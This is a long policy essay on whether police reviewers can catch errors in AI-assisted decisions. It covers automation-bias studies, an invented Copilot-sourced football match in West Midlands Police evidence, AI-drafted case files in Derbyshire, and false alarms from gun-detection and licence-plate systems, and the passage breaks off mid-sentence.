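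Officers have trusted the machine much more readily in the field. According to Green, observers of live facial recognition in London found that police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The difference from the Dutch results may arise because officers have strong views about how robbers escape but none about whether a stranger's face belongs to a wanted man. A superintendent faces both kinds of question, since long experience helps in judging whether a month of surveillance is a sensible way to find a drug supplier, but not whether this particular man is selling drugs.

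### A discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publicised a much larger experiment in January 2025, using data from the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had already taken a sums test or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

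About a third of the professionals worked without advice, and another third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when the system clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers therefore describe the professionals as averse to algorithms and did not observe automation bias.

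The advice still changed the results. Professionals without a system favoured women. Those with the fair system showed no such preference, and those with the generic system discriminated against women and against Italians. A tool can therefore change the decisions of a whole office even if nobody defers to it in most cases. An inspector who sees that superintendents often depart from a risk rating could be wrong to conclude that the rating has little influence. The test in the SCHUFA case is whether the recipient of a score draws strongly on it. A weak influence that pushes the same way in thousands of decisions could do as much harm as a strong one without meeting that test.

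In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they had put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. In its summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission concludes that individual oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Superintendents already get some of this data from reviews, which show what an operation has produced, but they learn nothing about the operations they refused.

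### When people do catch the error

The best evidence for human review comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. A tool gives them a score that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores for some calls.

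*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions about children in one county, where an accidental fault had caused a tool to misstate some risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Because the decisions were real and the fault was accidental, the study avoids the artificiality of an experiment. However, it covers only one tool in one county, and it shows that staff resisted wrong scores more than right ones, not that they caught every error.

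The staff could also compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The superintendent has the detective's application, but if software has summarised the intelligence, he or she may have no other account of the facts unless someone opens the original records.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that stronger performer, teams tended to do worse on tasks that involved making a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also did better where the person alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI alone outperformed the person. This is what one would expect if people are poor judges of when to overrule a more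 accurate machine.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they used much weaker AI systems than today's. Stronger systems will beat people at more tasks, and the pattern suggests that human corrections will then reduce accuracy more often. It is harder to say what this means for authorisations, because comparing the person, the machine and the team requires a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a phone number is correct, but not always to whether following a man's sister is proportionate.

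### Reviewing what a language model writes

A reviewer can compare a score with the file. When a language model writes the file, the reviewer has to judge the model's work from a document it produced. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that such models give fluent explanations with their advice, which makes the advice more credible. A pilot can learn the few situations in which an autopilot fails, but language models cover almost any subject, so an authorising officer can't easily learn where they are weak.

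*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the evidence, describes the largest recent experiment on how people check AI suggestions in general. In this randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is low-stakes work, and people may take more care over surveillance. But approval systems often make refusing take more effort than approving. Utah's judges, for example, must enter a reason when they deny a warrant. In signal detection terms, such a rule makes reviewers more reluctant to refuse but no less able to see faults.

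Research on legal AI suggests that how confident a model sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They did well on settled contract principles and older cases, but gave wrong answers with high confidence where Parliament had changed the law, as with the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The rate of these confident errors was as high as 31.7%.

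The same could happen in British policing. The rules on automated police decisions changed in February 2026, and plenty of older text describes the previous ones. A model trained on that text could present the old rule as current, and a superintendent who did not know about the change would have no reason to check.

The same researchers surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had come across fabricated legal citations said they checked AI output more often. The researchers think people start verifying after a machine has misled them. The link could also run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications. The survey relied on students' own reports of how often they checked. If the researchers are right, a new tool is most dangerous in its first months, before reviewers have seen it fail.

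West Midlands Police made this kind of mistake outside the laboratory when they relied on Copilot's account of disorder at a football match that never took place. The account was fluent and described an ordinary event, so nobody had a reason to doubt it. A fabricated sighting of the dealer outside a known supplier's house would be just as plausible, and a superintendent would find it much harder to check than a football fixture.

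Reviewers are starting to use the same tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey of American federal judges, in which more than 60% of the 112 who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. IPCO has also been exploring AI for its own work. A reviewer might soon ask one model to summarise an application that another model drafted. If both models tend to miss the same things, such as an informant's motive to lie, the summary adds little independent scrutiny but may make the reviewer more confident.

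A shared tool also repeats its errors across more cases than any individual reviewer sees. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, contrast the "retail bias" of one official with the "wholesale bias" of an automated system. In their example, a caseworker with an odd prejudice who handles 12 cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year, while a system with the same prejudice serving 300 caseworkers could affect 900,000.

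A tool that drafts surveillance applications might habitually write that officers considered less intrusive methods and found them unsuitable. Each superintendent would read one reasonable paragraph about one suspect. Only somebody who compared hundreds of applications would notice that the tool always writes this, whatever the facts of the case. Adensamer and Klausner acknowledge that automated systems also have advantages of scale, since they can treat similar cases alike and leave staff more time for difficult ones.

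### Does human oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the idea that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, and all of them assume that people can. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight do harm, because they make flawed tools look safe.

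People sometimes overrule algorithms badly. American judges, for example, often override a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also tend to be harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, so their discretion can add to the tool's own bias.

Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court was reassured that the judge in the case would have passed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it must be good enough to justify the change, because the judge's discretion does not improve it.

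Green also objects that oversight shifts the blame. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose the system escaped responsibility because someone below them was supposed to check its results.

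Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and then obtain public approval. He does not want to remove people from decisions, but he thinks an agency should improve or drop a tool that is too unreliable to use without frequent human correction.

Staff in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores, which defenders of human review can cite as evidence. Green mentions that study but gives more weight to the larger number that found the opposite. Selten and colleagues see their results as support for keeping human discretion, since officers did not follow the system blindly. But they agree with Green that individual officials cannot be the only safeguard, because officers are unlikely to correct recommendations that match their own prejudices.

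Another response is to improve the legal duty. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the EU's law for asking developers to make users aware of automation bias, when the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. They want technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people use AI. They also see a problem with enforcement, because proving that a reviewer gave in to automation bias requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows that.

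Green's argument also applies differently to surveillance, because he mainly criticises governments that add a person to an algorithmic process to make the algorithm acceptable. Britain required an authorising officer to approve surveillance long before software began preparing the papers. The law requires the officer to believe the surveillance is justified, and the public needs someone to hold to account. The officer would serve both purposes even if the review did not improve accuracy.

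Green's point about false reassurance still holds despite this difference. The East Midlands unit's promise to keep a person in the loop addressed who decides, but not whether Nectar's output was correct or whether that person could tell. A force that treats a superintendent's signature as a reason not to test its drafting tool is making the mistake Green describes. But his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is stronger than the current evidence supports. Results vary widely with the task and with what else the reviewer knows, and he accepts that better design could help somewhat.

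### How far the results apply to a superintendent

Trained officers doing their own job probably resist bad advice better than the participants in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid to do many small tasks and have little reason to care about the answer. All four that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks. Three other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the pattern is fairly clear.

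Other differences suggest that reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes in real work than in experiments. Experimenters put in many errors so that they have something to measure. In the Dutch study, 162 of the 294 recommendations went against police instinct. Faults in real applications are much rarer, and signal detection theory predicts that reviewers will miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Participants also have only a short task to do, whereas a superintendent has a division to run. A suspect who does not know about an application cannot point out a mistake in it.

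A superintendent who uses software should be compared with one working alone, who also makes mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes confirmation bias and extreme differences between judges who decide randomly assigned asylum cases. Some judges also seem to avoid long runs of the same decision, as if a refusal were due after several approvals. Software might reduce such errors while introducing others. The Dutch experiment needed its group that received no advice to test this.

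The evidence suggests that superintendents would question advice that clashes with their experience of how operations work, but miss plausible errors about facts they cannot see. Testing that prediction would mean studying reviewers in their own jobs. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County showed that this is possible when it worked with researchers on *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Like surveillance authorisations, default judgments are decided on papers from one side, in their case because the other side has failed to respond. No British police force is publicly known to have opened its authorisations to a study of this kind.

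## What can a reviewer do when the file itself is wrong?

A superintendent often has only the application to go on, so careful reading may not reveal an invented fact, such as a sighting that never happened. Nor will it show that the applicant has left out a fact that favours the target. A generic reason that would fit every case can look sensible in a single file, and a search for copied passages may miss it because a language model can word it differently each time.

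### How a summary loses a fact

Suppose the detective who wants to follow the suspected cocaine dealer asks a language model to summarise the intelligence. The records and the summary are invented.

| Date | Intelligence record | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | An informant reports that the man sells cocaine from his car outside a gym | Yes |
| 9 March | Another informant reports the same | Yes |
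| 12 March | A patrol sees three people visit the car in 20 minutes, each for under a minute | Yes |
| 17 March | Officers search the man, the car and a visitor. They find no drugs, but a box of second-hand phones, one of which the visitor has just bought online and come to collect | No |
| 20 March | A records check finds a 2019 conviction for possessing cocaine | Yes |

The summary reads: "Two independent sources report that the subject supplies cocaine from his vehicle. Officers have observed brief contacts consistent with street dealing, and he has a conviction for possession. Overt methods would alert him and would not identify his supplier."

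A superintendent who read all five records would probably refuse. The phones explain the short visits, and the informants may have seen the same visits and drawn the wrong conclusion. With only the summary, the superintendent would probably allow a team to follow the man, and anyone who gets into his car, for a month.

The summary also contains the other two faults. The model invented the claim that the informants were independent of each other, which nobody had established. The sentence about overt methods would fit almost any drug case.

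The software could have left out the search on 17 March without malfunctioning. If the detective asked it for the grounds for surveillance, the search was not one of them. The superintendent could discover the omission by asking whether anyone had ever searched the man, but nothing in the summary prompts that question. Even if the superintendent asked, a detective who had relied on the software instead of reading the records might not know the answer.

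### The match that never took place

The best-documented British case of an AI-invented fact in a police file concerned public order rather than a surveillance authorisation. West Midlands Police were advising Birmingham's safety advisory group, the city council's panel on safety at sports grounds, on whether Maccabi Tel Aviv fans should attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025.

The force first planned for the fans to attend, but changed its mind after a video meeting on 1 October with Dutch police about disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email.

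On 7 October the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, briefed the group. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the preliminary view that the briefing contained no material inaccuracy apart from a colleague's remark about burning flags. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander, who set the strategy, replied by letter on 10 October. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the letter contained false claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The group decided on the ban on 16 October.

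After a public outcry, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. The chair wanted evidence that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The silver commander wrote a report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match. Someone at the force told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

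The invented match entered the evidence eight days after the group had decided on the ban, so it helped to defend the decision but did not cause it. The AI-sourced claims in the letter of 10 October matter more because they came before the decision. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

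Several people could have caught the errors:

- The force's intelligence unit did not see all the material, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.
- The UK Football Policing Unit reviewed the force's intelligence, but its review is dated 21 October, two days before the report.
- The safety advisory group did not challenge the police enough, in the Home Affairs Committee's view. It accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

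Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, at least three of which conflicted with material the force already had. The silver commander wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but the force's records of the Dutch briefing gave the number as about 2,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. He accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river, but official Dutch reports that the force had assessed described one Maccabi supporter ending up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. He also wrote that several officers were injured, but the same reports recorded one injured officer, who had hearing loss.

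The errors came out because *The Sunday Times* obtained the report and asked the Dutch police about it. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. Others in the force knew about Copilot by then, but nobody had told him. He corrected his evidence on 12 January and retired within the week. The committee concluded that he had not meant to mislead it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

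In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not reached findings. The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's full report, published in September, recommends that chief constables apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product made with AI's help.

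Copilot was probably not to blame for the whole affair. The committee found that the tool produced the match and some of the false claims about Amsterdam, but Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case. Officers who already thought the fans were dangerous had little reason to doubt material that supported that view.

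An error in a surveillance application is unlikely to be discovered this way, because a newspaper would rarely obtain the file and no foreign police force would be reading about itself in it. The superintendent may be the only person outside the investigation who reads the application before the surveillance starts.

### Case files in Derbyshire

An officer can also use a language model to distort a file deliberately. Derbyshire Police suspended a detective over such an allegation, according to Irish Legal News' *England*. Unnamed sources allege that he used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. Prosecutors are reviewing an undisclosed number of rape convictions.

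The force is investigating him on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. It had made no arrest when the allegation became public. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, wrote in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* (2026) that the investigation was continuing without charges. Jaffer, reporting on a London Assembly hearing in December, places the officer in Dorset. This is probably a slip, because the description matches the Derbyshire case and no separate Dorset case appears to be public.

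The IOPC (2026) is investigating a Derbyshire detective, apparently a different one, for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions (the recorded choices that steer an investigation), assess risk and justify decisions. The force had allowed officers to use Copilot since May 2025, provided they did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data.

If the allegations are true, the second case is closer to surveillance authorisations. If a model supplied the reasons after the officer had decided, an inspector would find a record that looks complete but does not contain the officer's thinking.

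### The duty to disclose

The law deals with omissions mainly by placing a duty on the applicant. The surveillance code requires a fair and balanced case, and the duty is stricter in court applications where the judge hears only one side. In *Re Stanford International Bank* (2010), Lord Justice Hughes told prosecutors in this position to put on a "defence hat", meaning that they must work out what the absent person would say to the judge and then say it themselves. Police who apply for a search warrant in England and Wales must also disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their grounds.

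A court can quash a warrant if the missing information might reasonably have led the judge to refuse it, even if the omission was an honest mistake. American law is more forgiving of such mistakes. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must show that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant would have lacked probable cause without it. Many lower courts apply a similar test to omissions. An officer who trusted a model's summary could argue that they were careless, not reckless. Whether signing an unchecked summary counts as reckless would depend partly on what the officer knew about the tool's mistakes.

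The duty works well when the applicant knows the case. A detective who has read the record of the search on 17 March and leaves it out has clearly broken the code, but one who has read only the summary can honestly sign a misleading application. The code does require "all reasonable efforts" to take account of information that weakens the case, and it would be hard to argue that leaving five short records unopened meets that standard. It is less clear whether a detective has met it when software has sorted thousands of messages from a phone, since nobody could have read them all in the time available.

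### Who answers for a sentence nobody wrote

In Britain, the people who prepare and present a document answer for what is in it. According to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, Rachel Watson, the IOPC's director general, said that those who prepared and delivered the West Midlands report had to make reasonable efforts to ensure it was accurate. The later notices follow the same logic, covering the person alleged to have run the searches, the officer who compiled the briefing and the chief constable who may have overseen it.

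Alex Murray, who runs Police.AI, says all forces already have a policy that tells officers to check everything Copilot produces, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. Watson is less confident. In October 2026 the IOPC (2026) warned police chiefs that officers who use AI to save time could commit misconduct without knowing it, because they do not understand what their force allows.

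Thorne points out that reading the output and deciding it looks reasonable is a different check from comparing it with the evidence. The comparison uses up some of the time the software saved, so officers under pressure have a reason to skip it.

The superintendent is in a weaker position than the applicant. A superintendent misled by the file can sincerely hold the belief that section 28 of the surveillance Act requires, so the authorisation might be valid even though its factual basis is false. Disciplining the detective afterwards would not undo the intrusion.

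### American laws on AI-written reports

Two American states have passed laws on police reports that AI helped to write. Utah's took effect in May 2025 and California's in January 2026.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| The report must disclose that AI helped write it | Yes | Yes, and name the program |
| The officer must confirm having reviewed it | Yes | Yes, with a signature |
| The force must keep the AI's first draft | No | Yes, for as long as it keeps the report |
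| The force must keep an audit trail | No | Yes, including who used the AI and any recordings it worked from |

California's rule on drafts is the most useful for finding errors. With the first draft and the recording, a defence lawyer can see what the software invented or left out, and whether the officer corrected it. A disclosure label only warns the reader, and a signature proves little if the officer skimmed the report. The laws were written with police reports in mind, and an officer who copies a paragraph from a report into a warrant affidavit might not copy the label too. Britain has no equivalent statute.

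Police in Heber City, Utah, tested software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. In one draft, an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing on a television in the background. An officer would easily catch that error, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have attributed a threat to the suspect, which would have been much harder to spot.

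Documented errors of this kind in warrant applications are rare, perhaps because few forces could trace which sentences a model wrote. The closest examples involve facial recognition. Detroit police obtained a warrant for Robert Williams, who was innocent, after software matched his old driving licence photo to a blurred image of a shoplifter. His lawyers said the detective had not told the magistrate that the image was poor or that the witness who picked out his photo had never seen the thief in person. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed not to arrest people based on a facial recognition result alone, and to audit earlier cases in which police had used the technology to get a warrant.

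### People write bad applications too

None of these faults is new. In 2015 the Metropolitan Police obtained warrants to search the homes of Lord Bramall, a former head of the armed forces, and Harvey Proctor, a former MP. The evidence came from Carl Beech, who had invented a murderous paedophile ring of powerful men. Officers told the judge that his account had been consistent. Sir Richard Henriques, a retired judge who reviewed the investigation, found that it had not been, and that the officers had left out other facts that undermined Beech's account. Beech was sentenced to 18 years in prison in 2019.

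Officers have also long pasted standard paragraphs into their applications, and European judges have used templates to approve surveillance. A fair comparison therefore sets software against the officers who now do the work, who are often tired and convinced they have the right suspect.

Software could do some of the checking better than either the applicant or the reviewer. It could flag any sighting in an application that doesn't match a dated record. It could have compared the West Midlands report with the Dutch documents and flagged at least the three claims that conflicted with the force's own material. It could also compare hundreds of applications and detect when they all use the same paragraph about less intrusive methods. Police.AI is developing tools to prepare and quality-check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027, according to Thorne.

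Automated checks are weakest where the records are wrong or incomplete. A program that compared Beech's interviews might have detected that his story changed, but not that he had made all of it up. No program could recover the handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police. Omissions are harder to detect than inventions because the program has to search for evidence nobody has mentioned and judge whether it matters. If the same tool drafts and checks an application, it may miss the same record both times.

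A superintendent can already do part of this by hand, by asking for the original record behind the two or three facts that decide the case, asking what the detective found that weakens it, and asking who read the underlying intelligence. If nobody has read it, the superintendent can send the application back. In the invented case, opening five short records would have taken a few minutes and spared an innocent phone seller a month of surveillance.

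## What is different when the decision is to send armed officers?

A superintendent who doubts a surveillance application can send it back and decide the next day, but a firearms commander who hears that a man has a gun at a station may have only a minute or two, and often nothing to read except a call handler's notes. Mistakes also do more harm. A force can stop following somebody and destroy the recordings, but it cannot undo a shooting. Police rarely fire, but even when they don't, an innocent person may be made to kneel on the ground with guns pointed at them. No judge or IPCO official approves the decision beforehand, so outside scrutiny starts only after something has gone wrong.

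In an emergency, there is little paperwork for software to speed up. Software has more influence earlier, when the alarm is raised, because some alarms now come from cameras that detect guns, readers that match number plates and microphones that pick up gunfire.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside with three friends for a lift home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. At about 7 pm, Omnilert software that searches the school's camera images for guns flagged him.

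According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department are supposed to review each alert. If they validate it, they call the police, and if they cancel it, no one takes further action. Principals and other staff receive the same messages for information only.

The table covers events from the alert to the arrival of armed police. The district supplied most of the times. The software's confidence rating, the dispatch time and the claim that officers already had the picture come from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* and WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has tested those claims yet.

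| Time | Who could have stopped it | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | A reviewer at Omnilert | The image, with a confidence rating of 90% | Forwarded the alert to the district and the police |
| 7.05–7.06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | The alert | Cancelled it |
| 7.17 | The principal | The alert, and a cancellation text she had not noticed | Sent a screenshot to the school's police officer |
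| After 7.17 | The school's police officer | The principal's message and the screenshot | Called the local precinct, because school hours were over |
| 7.21 | The precinct | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Sent officers |
| 7.23 | The officers who arrived | The same report and, allegedly, the picture | Drew their guns |

At least six police cars came, according to the lawsuit. Officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found no gun.

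Three people reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it within two minutes. Police came anyway because the cancellation took effect only inside Omnilert's system, while the picture reached them by another route. The Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that, according to Maryland's Inspector General for Education, the principal had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image of the boy's hand. The cancellation arrived as another text, which someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook. She told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds, but the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says she overrode it.

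According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Her apparent doubt had disappeared by the time officers set out to find a person with a weapon.

Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the county police, and so did one of the three who correctly cancelled it. Anyone at the precinct who asked could have found out that it had been cancelled, but nobody seems to have asked.

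It makes more sense for the police to check the status of an alert when somebody reports one than to forbid principals to ring them. The check takes a single phone call and can happen while officers are driving. A principal who believes she is looking at a gun ought to ring the police, and in a real attack the central office might be slow or wrong.

Myriam Rogers, then the district's superintendent, said after the incident that the program "did what it was supposed to do" and that humans have to verify an alert before police respond, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. She described the design accurately, but that night the people who verified the alert and those who responded to it were working from different information.

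The inspector general recommended that fewer people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that training take place twice a year. The district said it had trained its principals before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. It retrained administrators in November 2025 and accepted the recommendations. A year later, it told TMZ that it was still using Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The students want a court to stop the district from using the system until training and procedures improve, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

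### What a 90% rating means

The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required police, according to the inspector general. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit counts all the others as false positives. Engel puts the number at 12 a day.

A confidence rating of 90% probably measures how closely a shape resembles the guns in the software's training images. It is very unlikely to mean a nine in ten chance of a gun, because guns are so rare in schools that even an object that looks very much like one is nearly always something else. An officer who hears "90%" over the radio and doesn't know this will expect an armed suspect.

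People also disagree about what caused the alert. The company blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the crisp packet. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the boy's hand. When police showed Allen the picture, he did not think it looked like a gun at all.

Schools can tolerate many false alarms if the response is mild. Baltimore City, a separate district, scans students at the door with a system called Evolv. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 entries trigger an alert each morning, or some 4,200 alerts, nearly always because of a laptop, a can or a drink container. The scanners found no weapons in one school year, and had found one BB gun by January of the next. Officials think the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, which would explain why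 they find so few. A false alarm there usually means a short wait for the student. An alert that brings armed officers needs to be far more reliable, or to be checked far more carefully.

### The number plate nobody read

In San Francisco, police skipped the check. Sessions (2014) set out the facts in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Late one evening in March 2009, a camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too blurred to read. The officers in the car already had a suspect in custody, so they put the match out over the radio. The dispatcher confirmed that the number was wanted, but it belonged to a grey GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

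Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw the Lexus pass and noticed that the first three characters of the plate matched. He followed it and stopped behind it at a red light with nothing blocking his view, but never read the whole plate. When other officers arrived, he pulled Green over. At least four officers drew guns, including a shotgun. Green, who was 47 and had no criminal record, got down on her knees with difficulty, and Kim handcuffed her. He ran her full plate number and discovered the mistake only after searching her and the car. By her account, the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes.

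The department trained its officers to verify a match before stopping a car by reading the plate themselves and confirming that the number was really wanted. An officer in the camera car had confirmed the number, but nobody had read the plate. No policy specified whose job that was. The city argued that this was the job of the officers with the camera, and that Kim could assume they had done it because they never told him otherwise.

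The trial judge agreed with the city and dismissed the case, but the appeals court reversed, noting that both sides accepted that an unconfirmed match does not by itself justify a stop. An officer may rely on what a colleague reports, but Kim's colleague had not reported reading the plate. A jury could find that Kim should have asked, particularly as he knew that the make, model and colour were wrong. Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the full plate.

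The court then considered the guns separately. Even with good grounds to stop a car, officers generally need a further reason to point weapons and use handcuffs, such as information that the suspect is armed, or resistance at the scene. Green cooperated throughout, and nobody had suggested that she was armed. The court thought that the suspicion of a stolen car was not necessarily enough, and it noted evidence that officers could have kept their weapons pointed at the ground.

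The appeals court did not find that Kim had broken the law, because it was only deciding whether a jury should hear the case. But in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit treated the *Green* decision as clearly established law. Officers in the region can now be liable for a high-risk stop made on reasonable suspicion alone, and cannot easily claim the immunity that protects officials when the law is unclear.

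An officer who passes on a machine's match could prevent this kind of error by adding a few words, such as "plate not confirmed". Kim would then have known that nobody had checked the plate.

### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

Chicago began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and estimates where it came from, in 2018. In 2021 the city's inspector general examined every alert from January 2020 to May 2021. Police responded to 50,176 alerts and found evidence of a gun offence in 4,556 (9.1%), according to The Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter's value; ACLU concerned*. Only 1,056 alerts (2.1%) led directly to officers stopping somebody.

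SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general had audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. Both points are fair, and the inspector general had admitted the gaps in the data. Failing to find evidence does not prove that nobody fired, since a gunman may pick up the cartridge cases or shoot from a moving car. But about nine times out of ten, officers sent to a reported shooting could document no gun crime.

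The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Departments Use ShotSpotter Technology* also found evidence that the alerts had changed how some officers saw and treated people in areas where alerts were frequent. An officer who has responded to many alerts on one street may treat the next person there as a likely gunman, even if that person has no connection to any alert. In March 2021 an alert led to the police shooting of 13-year-old Adam Toledo, according to a news report that the Pulitzer Center republished.

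Chicago switched the system off in September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract. Most of the city council wanted to keep the sensors, partly because they could bring help to shooting victims when nobody rang the emergency number. The audit figures therefore describe a system that Chicago no longer uses, although other American cities still use the technology.

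### What two minutes cost

Checking takes time, and delay during a real attack can lead to deaths. At London Bridge in June 2017, three men with a van and knives killed eight people, although armed police shot the attackers dead eight minutes after the first emergency call. In Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, police reached a school within minutes but waited 77 minutes before confronting a gunman who killed 19 children and two teachers. They waited because commanders treated him as a barricaded suspect when he was still a danger to the children around him, not because of a slow approval process.

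Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that might be a gun to trained people, because missing a real one is "the worst possible outcome". In January 2025, the system failed to detect a gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. It raised no alert, so faster approval would not have helped. Futurism reported that a lawyer for people suing over the shooting complained to Ars Technica about the list of conditions that must hold for the software to work.

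Where there is an alert, a simple rule shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that the gun is real, *D* the harm that a delay for checking would cause if it is, and *F* the harm of sending armed officers to a false alarm. Sending them before anyone checks does less harm on average if

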